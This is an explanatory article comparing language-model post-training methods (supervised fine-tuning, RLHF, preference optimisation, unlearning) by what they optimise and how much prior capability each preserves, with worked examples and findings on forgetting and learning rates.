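# Training methods compared by what they optimise, and what each preserves of a model's capabilities

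## What a training method optimises and what it means to retain a capability

A large language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write an answer, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the answer has probability 0.36. Researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action and the finished answer as a trajectory. This vocabulary is useful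 because methods that look very different, such as copying human answers or raising a score, all change the probabilities of answers.

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which usually number in the billions. Training changes these weights. The developer picks an objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model's output on a batch of text. An objective that training lowers is called a loss. At each gradient step, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure does nothing to preserve skills that are irrelevant to the batch. If the model uses some of the same weights for French grammar and Python syntax, training on a batch of Python code shifts those weights to lower the loss on Python, even if the model gets worse at French.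 The resulting fall in performance on earlier tasks is called forgetting.

Pretraining is the first stage. Its loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text, and it leaves the model with broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights afterwards, such as teaching the model to answer questions, reason at length or decline some requests, and occasionally removing a body of knowledge. In many of these stages, the developer measures change against a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken just before the stage begins. The reference therefore usually changes from stage to stage, and staying close to it in a later stage does not restore a skill that an earlier one damaged.

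### Distance from the reference model

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of answers,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all answers y, of P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The average is weighted by the probabilities of P, the distribution written first, so swapping P and Q can change the result.

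Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one by algebra and one by a drawn construction, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives algebra 0.99 and the construction 0.01. With the policy written first, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or 0.64 nats. With the reference first, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.61 nats. If further training pushes the probability of the construction towards zero, the policy-first value approaches ln 2, about 0.69, while the reference-first value grows without limit.

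A policy-first divergence penalty stays small even when the policy drops an entire way of solving a problem, provided that another way was already common. The penalty is much larger when training makes a rare answer common. If the reference had given the construction a probability of 0.01 and training raised it to 0.5, the policy-first divergence would be 1.61. A policy-first penalty therefore mainly limits answers that were improbable under the reference, while a reference-first penalty mainly preserves those that were probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy-first form in its general template for post-training and gives stability as the penalty's main purpose.

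A KL value is also an average over some set of prompts. If that set contains ordinary chat but no Latin, a policy can stay within 0.1 nats of its reference even though its Latin translations have changed drastically.

### Whose text the model trains on

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, such as a human expert, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues separate this from the older distinction between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing through fresh interaction. For example, if a developer collects new demonstrations from human experts every week, the dataset grows but all of it is off-policy.

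Off-policy text can contain behaviour that the model would almost never produce, which is hard to teach with on-policy training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 0.16 per cent, so there is nearly always nothing to reinforce. The advantage of on-policy text is that it contains the model's own mistakes. When a model trains on a demonstrated proof, the lines before any given token come from the demonstrator and are presumably correct. The model therefore never practises repairing an error in its own earlier lines, which it will have to do when it writes proofs unaided.

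### Four questions for sorting methods

Post-training methods can be compared by what quantity training raises or lowers, who or what supplies the information in that quantity, whose text the model trains on, and what limits how much the model changes. The table gives typical answers, but most of the methods have variants that would change an entry.

| Method | Quantity | Source of the signal | Text | Limit on change |
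|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Probability of demonstrated answers | Human or machine demonstrators | Off-policy | None in the basic loss |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Score from a reward model, itself trained on human comparisons | People who compare answers | On-policy | Usually a KL penalty |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Margin of preferred over rejected answers, relative to the reference | People or models that compare answers | Usually off-policy | Reference model inside the loss |
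| Verifiable rewards | Share of answers that pass a check | A program, such as a test suite | On-policy | Clipped steps, sometimes a KL penalty |
| Distillation | Closeness to a teacher model's token probabilities | The teacher | Either | None in the basic loss |
| Refusal training | Probability of, or reward for, declining harmful requests | Written refusals, comparisons or rules | Either | As in the method that carries it |
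| Unlearning | Often the loss on unwanted material, which training raises | A developer's selection of what should go | Usually off-policy | Often a term for material to keep |
| Penalties | Distance from the reference, which training holds down | The reference model | As in the method that carries it | The penalty itself |
| Freezing and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | None of their own | None | As in the method that carries them | Only some weights, or a small added matrix, can change |

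Real methods combine entries. In RLHF, for example, the policy maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is a constant, β, times the KL divergence from the reference model. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, while with a very large β the policy hardly changes. Refusal training is defined by its purpose and uses SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning. Penalties and freezing only set the limit, so they have no effect until a developer adds them to another method. Even when the limit is "none", the number and size of the gradient steps bound the change, so two SFT runs with identical entries can end far apart if one is twenty times as long.

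One quantity can be rewritten as another too easily for us to sort training methods by quantity alone, though that would be simpler and much of the literature does it. Jiang and colleagues, following earlier work, rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning in which the demonstrated answer gets a reward equal to the reciprocal of its current probability and every other answer gets zero. If the policy gives the demonstration one chance in a million, the reward is a million. They conclude from this that the two objectives reduce to one. The algebra is right, but nobody could run SFT in that form, because the policy would produce that demonstration only about once in a million draws. SFT still has to get the demonstrated answer from outside the policy, and the rewriting doesn't remove that difference from reinforcement learning.

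### Two published classifications

Zhao and colleagues classify training methods first by where the text comes from, because this determines which situations the model trains on and which of its failures training can expose. The form of the loss and the source of the feedback come second. Under this scheme, preference training is off-policy when it uses a fixed set of answer pairs and closer to on-policy when the developer keeps refreshing the pairs from the current model, although the loss may be the same. Distillation splits in the same way.

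To describe how a training stage changes a model, Zhao and colleagues define effective support as the set of pairs of text-so-far and next token that occur with at least some small frequency, ε, when the policy answers a given range of prompts. A stage can add pairs to the set, shift probability among pairs already there, or push pairs out. They call the last of these support attrition, and it is the closest the scheme comes to a definition of forgetting. It depends on an arbitrary threshold. With ε at 1 per cent, a pair that falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent counts as lost, yet a user who samples a few hundred answers can still see it. Zhao and colleagues present effective support as a tool for comparison and say that forgetting cannot be inferred from a method's label. On-policy training, for example, does not necessarily preserve more just because it starts from answers the model already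 gives. They do not set out to cover unlearning or weight freezing.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) uses a quite different scheme, describing 48 techniques by mechanism (what changes), goal, data, persistence (how long the change lasts), scope (how much of the model it touches) and type of model. It is meant for people who must document a change to a model, for instance under the EU's AI Act or the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. The scheme shows clearly when a technique limits which weights can change. A detachable LoRA adapter counts as a modular change that a developer can undo by removing the adapter, while full fine-tuning alters the whole model. The taxonomy also covers unlearning, whose goal is to remove knowledge and whose data is a list of things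 to forget.

The classification by Afdideh and colleagues has no separate entry for the training objective. They deliberately leave loss functions, reward shaping and optimisation constraints out of the mechanism dimension, reasoning that whatever shapes the gradient, the physical event is an update of the weights. They expect a change of objective to show up in the goal, in the data and in separate documentation of the training protocol. As a result, RLHF and DPO have nearly the same profile. Both permanently update the weights of language models, for alignment and safety, using preference pairs. The one difference is that RLHF also produces a reward model. Setting β to zero would change none of the six entries, although β can determine how far training moves the model. "Permanent" means that the altered weights stay in place from one session to the next, and does not indicate whether a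 skill lost in training is hard to recover.

Zhao and colleagues' scheme is a good starting point for understanding why a model cannot learn a proof technique from its own attempts, and Afdideh and colleagues' scheme for explaining to an auditor what can be rolled back. Zhao and colleagues also list a typical risk to the model's other abilities for each family of methods. For SFT, the entry includes forgetting behaviour that the model used to show reliably. They do not quantify these risks, and neither Afdideh and colleagues' six dimensions nor the four questions above cover such losses, so how much a particular model has lost has to be measured.

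### Capability and displayed performance

A developer may want a model to retain some capabilities and lose others. Suppose a company trains a chemistry assistant to give no help with nerve agents. It wants the assistant to remain as good at balancing equations and planning ordinary syntheses. People call any loss of these abilities the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety. The company would also like the assistant to lose the ability to help with nerve agents, but the training may only make that ability appear to be gone.

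Both concerns are about capability, meaning what the model can do under some reasonable way of asking. A test records displayed performance, which is what the model did under one particular way of asking. The two differ often enough to matter. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand the errors of models that had been further trained for programming. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might reply and then continue into computer code, often with the answer embedded in it, which made the answer hard for the scoring program to extract. Other coding models, given multiple-choice questions whose options were numbers, gave the number when the test required the letter. Both kinds of error can lower a score in the same way as lost knowledge. Including a few worked examples in the prompt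 eased the problem, which suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure of forgetting may record a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. They add that measured improvements may likewise reflect abilities that have become easier to draw out, since a pretrained model often needs an elaborate prompt to show what a fine-tuned one will show when asked simply.

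For wanted skills, such as solving chemistry homework, treating a low test score as proof of a lost capability can make training look more destructive than it was. For unwanted skills, the same mistake can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents scores zero whether or not it could answer.

### Scores before and after

The simplest measure of retention is accuracy on a fixed set of questions before and after training, but gains cancel losses. Of 100 questions, a model may answer 70 correctly both before and after training, having lost 15 and gained 15 others. Harmon and colleagues argue that such questions are not interchangeable, since recalling one president does not make up for forgetting another. They separately count the share of questions that go from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and the share that go from wrong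 to right, which they call backward transfer. The fall in average accuracy equals forgetting minus backward transfer, so it does not determine either one. If accuracy drops from 80 to 70 per cent, forgetting could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if the model gained nothing, to 30 per cent, if it gained every question it had previously missed.

Multiple-choice tests add noise from guessing, and Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of it. They assume that a model which lacks an answer picks at random among the k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then one lucky hit, so the share of lucky hits is the error rate divided by k − 1. In the example with four options, the error rate before training is 20 per cent and lucky hits make up 6.7 per cent of all questions. After training 30 per cent of answers are wrong, so about 0.067 × 0.30, or 2 per cent, of questions should go from right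 to wrong by luck alone. If the raw forgetting was 10 per cent, the corrected figure is 8. (Harmon and colleagues print "about 6%" for this case, which does not follow from their formula.)

The correction needs only two accuracies and the number of options, but it assumes that models guess uniformly and that their guesses before and after training are independent. A model that can rule out two implausible options will guess correctly more often than this assumes. The correction also does not cover flips caused by random sampling. The models in this study drew their answers partly at random, as chat models usually do, and a question that a model gets right half the time will go from right to wrong in a quarter of paired runs with no training in between. Scoring the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) twice would show how large this effect is.

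Harmon and colleagues used the corrected measure to compare almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, divided into close to 100 subject areas. They found less forgetting than most earlier experiments on sequential training had led them to expect. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses, which were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, but also substantial gains in mathematics. A single average would have let these gains offset the losses. For models trained to reason, they reported SFT and reinforcement learning together because the patterns were similar. This is useful evidence against sweeping claims for either method, but it is weak because the models also differed in data, size and starting point.

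### Retention at equal learning

A method can appear to preserve capabilities because it teaches the model little, so any comparison of forgetting needs to account for how much each method teaches. In one of Harmon and colleagues' cases, Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it also gained almost nothing on the mathematics benchmarks that its training was meant to improve. They conjecture that the model had hardly changed.

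The remedy is to compare trade-off frontiers. For each method, researchers train many versions with different step sizes, training lengths and penalty strengths, and score each version on the new task and the old tasks. The frontier is the best old-task score at each level of new-task performance. The numbers below are invented, for two methods that start from the same model, which scores 40 on the new task and 80 on the old ones.

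| New-task score | Old-task score, method A | Old-task score, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 78 | 79 |
| 65 | 74 | 77 |
| 75 | 66 | 72 |

Comparing one checkpoint per method can confuse the effect of the method with the effect of run length. Suppose method B retains more old skill than method A at every level of new-task performance, with a 6-point advantage at a new-task score of 75. A paper might report only a short run of A, which scored 55 on the new task and 78 on old skills, and a long run of B, which scored 75 and 72. A would appear to lose 2 points of old skill and B 8, so readers would choose A to protect the model, even though the difference came mostly from run length.

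Frontiers have their own limitations. They depend on how thoroughly each method's settings were searched, so a team that tries forty settings of its own method and three of a rival's will make its own look better than it is, even without any dishonesty. Two frontiers may also cross, in which case neither method is better in general. And the old-task score on the vertical axis is usually an average, which can hide losses on individual tasks.

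### The cost of relearning

None of these measures can distinguish a lost skill from one that no longer shows. A simple first test is to change the way of asking, by adding worked examples or rewording the prompt. A more thorough test is to retrain the model on the missing skill and measure how many examples, steps or hours of computing it takes to recover the old score. That amount is then compared with what it takes to teach the skill to a comparable model that never had it. If an unlearned model regains its old score after 100 examples and a model without the background needs 50,000, the unlearning suppressed the skill. If both need about 50,000, "removed" is the better word. Results can fall anywhere between these two cases, so it makes more sense to report the ratio of the two amounts than to argue over the label.

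The same test can show that a wanted skill was not lost. If a language comes back after a few dozen gradient steps, the model never really lost it. The test is harder to apply to unwanted skills. The least training a team has needed to recover a skill is only an upper limit on what is required, because somebody with a better recipe may need less. A claim of removal is therefore only as strong as the attempts to recover the skill. A truly comparable model is also hard to get, because it must have gone through the same pretraining without the material in question. For a large model, that means paying for pretraining twice.

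## Imitating demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to give demonstrated answers a high probability, is usually the first stage of post-training.

### From a demonstration to a gradient

The training program feeds the model a prompt x followed by a demonstrated answer y. At each position in the answer, it reads off the probability π that the model gives to the next demonstrated token. The cross-entropy loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give in this form, adds up the negative logarithms:

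loss = − the sum, over all positions t in the answer, of ln π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

The loss excludes the prompt's tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02 nats. This equals −ln 0.36, the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability.

The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to these scores is the model's probabilities minus a target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Suppose the demonstration continues with "Hence", while the model gives "So" a probability of 0.7, "Hence" 0.2 and "Thus" 0.1. The gradient step raises the score of "Hence" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the scores of "So" and "Thus" in proportion to 0.7 and 0.1. "So" would have been just as good, but its score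 is lowered most because the model gave it the highest probability. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) objects to this feature of SFT and argues that a demonstration shows one correct answer without showing that the alternatives are wrong.

Averaged over many demonstrations, the loss splits into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the demonstrated answers + KL(data‖model).

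The entropy measures how varied the demonstrated answers to each prompt are. Training cannot change it, so lowering the loss means lowering KL(data ‖ model). If half the demonstrations solve a geometry problem by one algebraic method and half by another, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that gives each method a probability of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.92 nats, of which 0.22 is divergence. The divergence reaches zero when each method has a probability of 0.5, which leaves none for solving the problem by drawing a construction, as the model may have done before training.

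This formula has no term for performance on other tasks, so two models that give the same probabilities on the demonstrations have the same loss, even if only one of them can still translate Latin.

### An optimum without the old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove what follows from this in a very simple setting. Their model is a mixture of two components, one for old behaviour and one for new:

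model = β × old + (1 − β) × new.

Both components already have the right form, and training can only adjust β, the weight on the old one. Suppose the old component produces drawn constructions, the new one produces algebra, and no text could come from both. If all the training data is algebra, the model gives each demonstration 1 − β times the probability that the new component alone would. The KL divergence is therefore ln(1/(1 − β)), which is 0.69 nats at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero only at β = 0. The optimum is therefore to give the old behaviour no weight, even though the model had a perfect copy of it from the start.

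The result also holds when the components overlap, as long as they are not identical. Training pushes β down by an amount proportional to β minus the average probability that a new demonstration came from the old component. For well-separated components, that probability is close to zero, so it barely reduces the push.

Replay, which means mixing earlier data into the training set, moves the optimum. If a share λ of the training data comes from the old component, the divergence is zero at β = λ and positive everywhere else. With 5 per cent old data, the optimal model shows the old behaviour 5 per cent of the time, which may not be the share the developer wanted. To get constructions in half of all answers, a developer has to include them in half of the training examples.

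The proof assumes unlimited data and infinitely small training steps, and it concerns an optimum that training approaches but never reaches. For components that do not overlap, the equation for the push implies that β falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 10 units of training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size) and reaches 0.01 in about 100. Each further tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as long. Real SFT usually stops after a few passes through the data, so it can leave much of the old behaviour in place.

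A more serious limitation is that the mixture has no prompts, so making new answers more probable always makes old ones less probable. In a language model, answers to a Latin prompt and answers to a Python prompt have separate probability distributions. Training on Python can damage Latin only through the model's shared weights, which have no counterpart in a mixture with fixed components. The theorem fits best where the old and new behaviours are alternative answers to the same prompts, such as two ways of solving a problem. It explains why the loss does not favour keeping the old behaviour, but it cannot be used to predict how far a Latin score will fall.

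### Learning rate

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in small neural networks in 1989, and Luo and colleagues reported it in continually fine-tuned language models in 2023. Recent measurements vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT cut general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average, while other runs lose almost nothing.

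Much of this variation comes from the learning rate, the number multiplied by the gradient to get the change in the weights. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller learning rate could greatly reduce the damage while keeping performance in the target domain similar. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reran settings in which earlier papers had found severe forgetting, changing only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of demonstrations behind each gradient step). The new tasks in the table are MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check; and ToolUse, which tests whether a model chooses the right call to a piece of software. All figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

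| Model | New task | Learning rate, batch size | New task | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.00005, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.00001, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 0.00005, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 0.000005, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToolUse | 0.00005, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToolUse | 0.00001, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |

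A developer who chose the Qwen run with the best ToolUse score would gain 1 point on ToolUse, or a single question out of 97, but lose more than 9 points on other tests. Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum of the new-task gain and the change on old tests. To reduce the number of runs needed, they start with the smallest batch and do a binary search over learning rates, trying a lower rate whenever old scores have dropped by more than 2 points. This took four runs per task instead of 21, and on two of the three tasks it found the same settings as the full search.

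Gentle settings did not always work. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tests. Limiting the loss to 3 points reduced the gain to 7.3.

The table's runs also differ in batch size, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) come closer to isolating it in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They trained four models of about 1 billion parameters on a set of dialogues at a range of learning rates. Every model lost some general capability, and at the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more.

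They explain this by what happens within one gradient step. As the step gets longer, the model's internal features keep rotating at a roughly constant rate, but the loss falls more and more slowly. Two half-length steps therefore cause about as much rotation as one full step and lower the loss further, so at a high learning rate the features rotate more in total before the model reaches the same loss. The distance the weights move seems to be a poorer guide to forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues tracked it by several measures and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't.

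Forgetting also depends on the state of the model before SFT. Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights of checkpoints from different points in pretraining and measured how much the outputs changed. Later checkpoints were more sensitive, and they forgot more when fine-tuned at the same high learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped just when its developers began to lower the pretraining learning rate. They regard this as good evidence but do not claim to have shown causation. They also compare training loss rather than performance on new examples of the task, so developers can't use their results to estimate how much less of a new skill a model would learn at a lower rate.

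Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same pattern in models with 6 million parameters, which they trained to a fixed loss on English and then to the same loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates in fine-tuning preserved more English, with diminishing returns.

Lowering the learning rate does not always preserve more of a model's existing abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base scored 64.2 per cent on IFEval before training. After one pass of SFT on reasoning demonstrations, it scored 54.3 per cent with a learning rate of 0.00005 and 40.5 per cent with 0.00001. The model also learned less at the lower rate, scoring 28.7 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 44.3 per cent at the higher rate. A second pass at the lower rate raised the AIME score to 39.0 per cent but left IFEval at 41.6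 per cent. Perhaps a short run at the lower rate moved the model away from its old way of answering before it had properly learned the new one.

### Number of passes

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied repeated training passes over datasets from four customers of their employer, the AI infrastructure company Baseten. After about two passes, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which indicates that the model was memorising its training examples. Further passes did not improve its answers on the task, and its ability to follow general instructions declined. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but did not raise the useful number of passes much beyond two.

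Cutting the number of passes cannot undo the effect of a high learning rate. Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in training, and Rofin and colleagues found that internal features changed fastest in the first steps. When Joshi and colleagues added a third pass at a low learning rate, the model improved modestly on the new task and forgot little more.

Longer training may still affect whether an old skill can be recovered. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models quickly stopped showing the behaviour that depended on the missing rules, but their internal representations of it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. In this small, artificial case, SFT suppressed a capability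 well before it began to remove it.

The pattern of losses in larger models is compatible with suppression. After the bar-examination training, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3 to 52.9 per cent on MATH, where it has to write out a solution, and from 73.3 to 50.4 on IFEval. On MMLU, which only compares fixed options, it went from 71.8 to 71.6. Zhu and colleagues trained four other models on ToolUse, and their IFEval scores fell by 8 to 13 points while their MMLU scores fell by less than 3. These models have evidently kept most of the knowledge that MMLU tests. It is less clear whether they can still do the mathematics, because MATH and MMLU differ in content as well as format. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same capability in both formats.

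### Unfamiliar demonstrations

The less probable a demonstrated token was under the model, the harder the gradient pushes its score up. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, turn this observation into a bound. In one gradient step with learning rate η on a batch with average loss L,

rise in old-task loss ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L,

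where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. To derive it, they first show that one step can change the log-probability of an old answer only by an amount limited by the length of the step. The length is η times the size of the gradient, and the gradient is in turn at most a constant times √L. When steps are small the first term dominates, so a batch with a loss of 4 nats has twice the bound of a batch with a loss of 1.

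This is only an upper limit, and actual forgetting may be far lower. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Prashant and colleagues, like most developers, train with AdamW. This optimiser rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily produce a large step.

If unfamiliar tokens cause the most forgetting, one remedy is to give them less weight. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) describes several methods that do this as ordinary SFT with each token's loss multiplied by its own weight. In DFT, the weight is the probability the model currently gives the token, so a token with probability 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as in ordinary SFT. But the unfamiliar tokens may be what the developer wants to teach. Prashant and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, whose biographies no model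 could have learned in pretraining. They measured forgetting as the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: TOFU accuracy | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: TOFU accuracy | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Plain SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
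| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | 58.8 | −4.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

DFT preserved Qwen3-4B's existing capabilities mainly because the model learned almost nothing new. A small learning rate also prevented it from learning much of the new material, unlike in most of Joshi and colleagues' experiments. The difference in training material is a plausible reason. A model can improve on MMLU partly by making better use of information it already has, but it has to learn an invented author's birthplace from scratch.

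Prashant and colleagues' own method, FINCH, makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent loss, up to a cap. The steps are therefore short at first and lengthen as the model learns the demonstrations, which fits the evidence that most damage happens early. FINCH's advantage over plain SFT may be smaller than the table suggests, because Prashant and colleagues chose the other methods' checkpoints for the best accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues showed that choosing checkpoints this way can make SFT look much more destructive than it needs to be.

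### Rewriting the demonstrations

A developer can also bring the demonstrations closer to the model's own output before training begins. Yu and colleagues describe methods that replace the expert's answers with text from the model. If the model already answers a prompt correctly, its answer becomes the demonstration. If it fails, it is given the reference answer to rewrite in its own words, and the rewrite is used if it is correct. In a related method, a stronger model corrects only the faulty steps of an answer.

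An expert's solution to a physics problem might be terser than the model's own and use different notation, so much of the gradient in plain SFT goes toward matching style. If the solution is first rewritten in the model's style, most tokens are ones the model would probably have chosen anyway, and the remaining loss falls mainly on the steps it did not know.

Having the model rephrase a demonstration should help most when the demonstration is unfamiliar because of its wording. It doesn't make an unfamiliar fact, such as the birthplace of an invented author, any more probable to the model. Rephrasing is counterproductive when the model is meant to learn the wording itself, as when a company wants answers in its house style. Someone also has to check the rewrites. In mathematics a program can compare final answers, but no simple test can detect whether a rewritten legal argument has lost an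 important qualification.

### What a lower loss secures

A sufficiently small SFT gradient step raises the combined probability of the demonstrations in its batch, but the model may still not write them, even when given the prompts it was trained on. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten thousand lowers the loss by 11.5 nats, but a user would still almost never see that answer. The loss does not constrain what the model does on prompts outside the training set.

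## Optimising a reward model learned from human preferences

In SFT, somebody has to write every answer the model learns from. Comparing answers is often easier, since people can usually tell which of two is better even when they could not have written either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses such comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

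### From comparisons to scores

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model whose last layer they replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r.

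The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the choice people made, so it is 0.31 nats if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Each gradient step widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer, and the change is largest when the reward model had predicted the opposite choice.

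The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, because the answer may only have beaten worse ones. The comparisons also don't show whether a poem with a score of 2 is better than a tax calculation with a score of 1. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, which gives the scores a convenient zero point but doesn't make them comparable across prompts.

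The difference between two answers' reward scores reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other. If 60 per cent of people prefer a formal reply and 40 per cent a casual one, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A single score per answer cannot represent the two groups' different tastes. Such disagreement is common, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on only about 73 per cent of comparisons.

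### Reward minus a penalty

In the second stage, the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) over its own answers − β × KL(policy‖reference),

where the reference is usually the model after SFT. Most developers have done this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017.

In each round of PPO, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts from each score β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The amount subtracted, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from the text so far. The gradient step raises the probabilities of an answer's tokens if the answer does better than predicted and lowers them if it does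 worse.

Generating answers is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers, which PPO handles by clipping. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the answer was generated. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the update favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. For example, a token from a good answer that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing after it reaches 0.12, although updates from other tokens may still raise its probability.

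Clipping limits how much the model changes in each batch, but only the KL penalty compares it with the original model. If a token's probability grew by a fifth in each of ten batches, it would rise from 0.10 to 0.62.

### The ideal solution

With one prompt and a policy that can take any probabilities at all, the best policy has an exact formula. The objective for that prompt is the sum, over all answers y, of

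π(y) × [ r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by a constant Z, which makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

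The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

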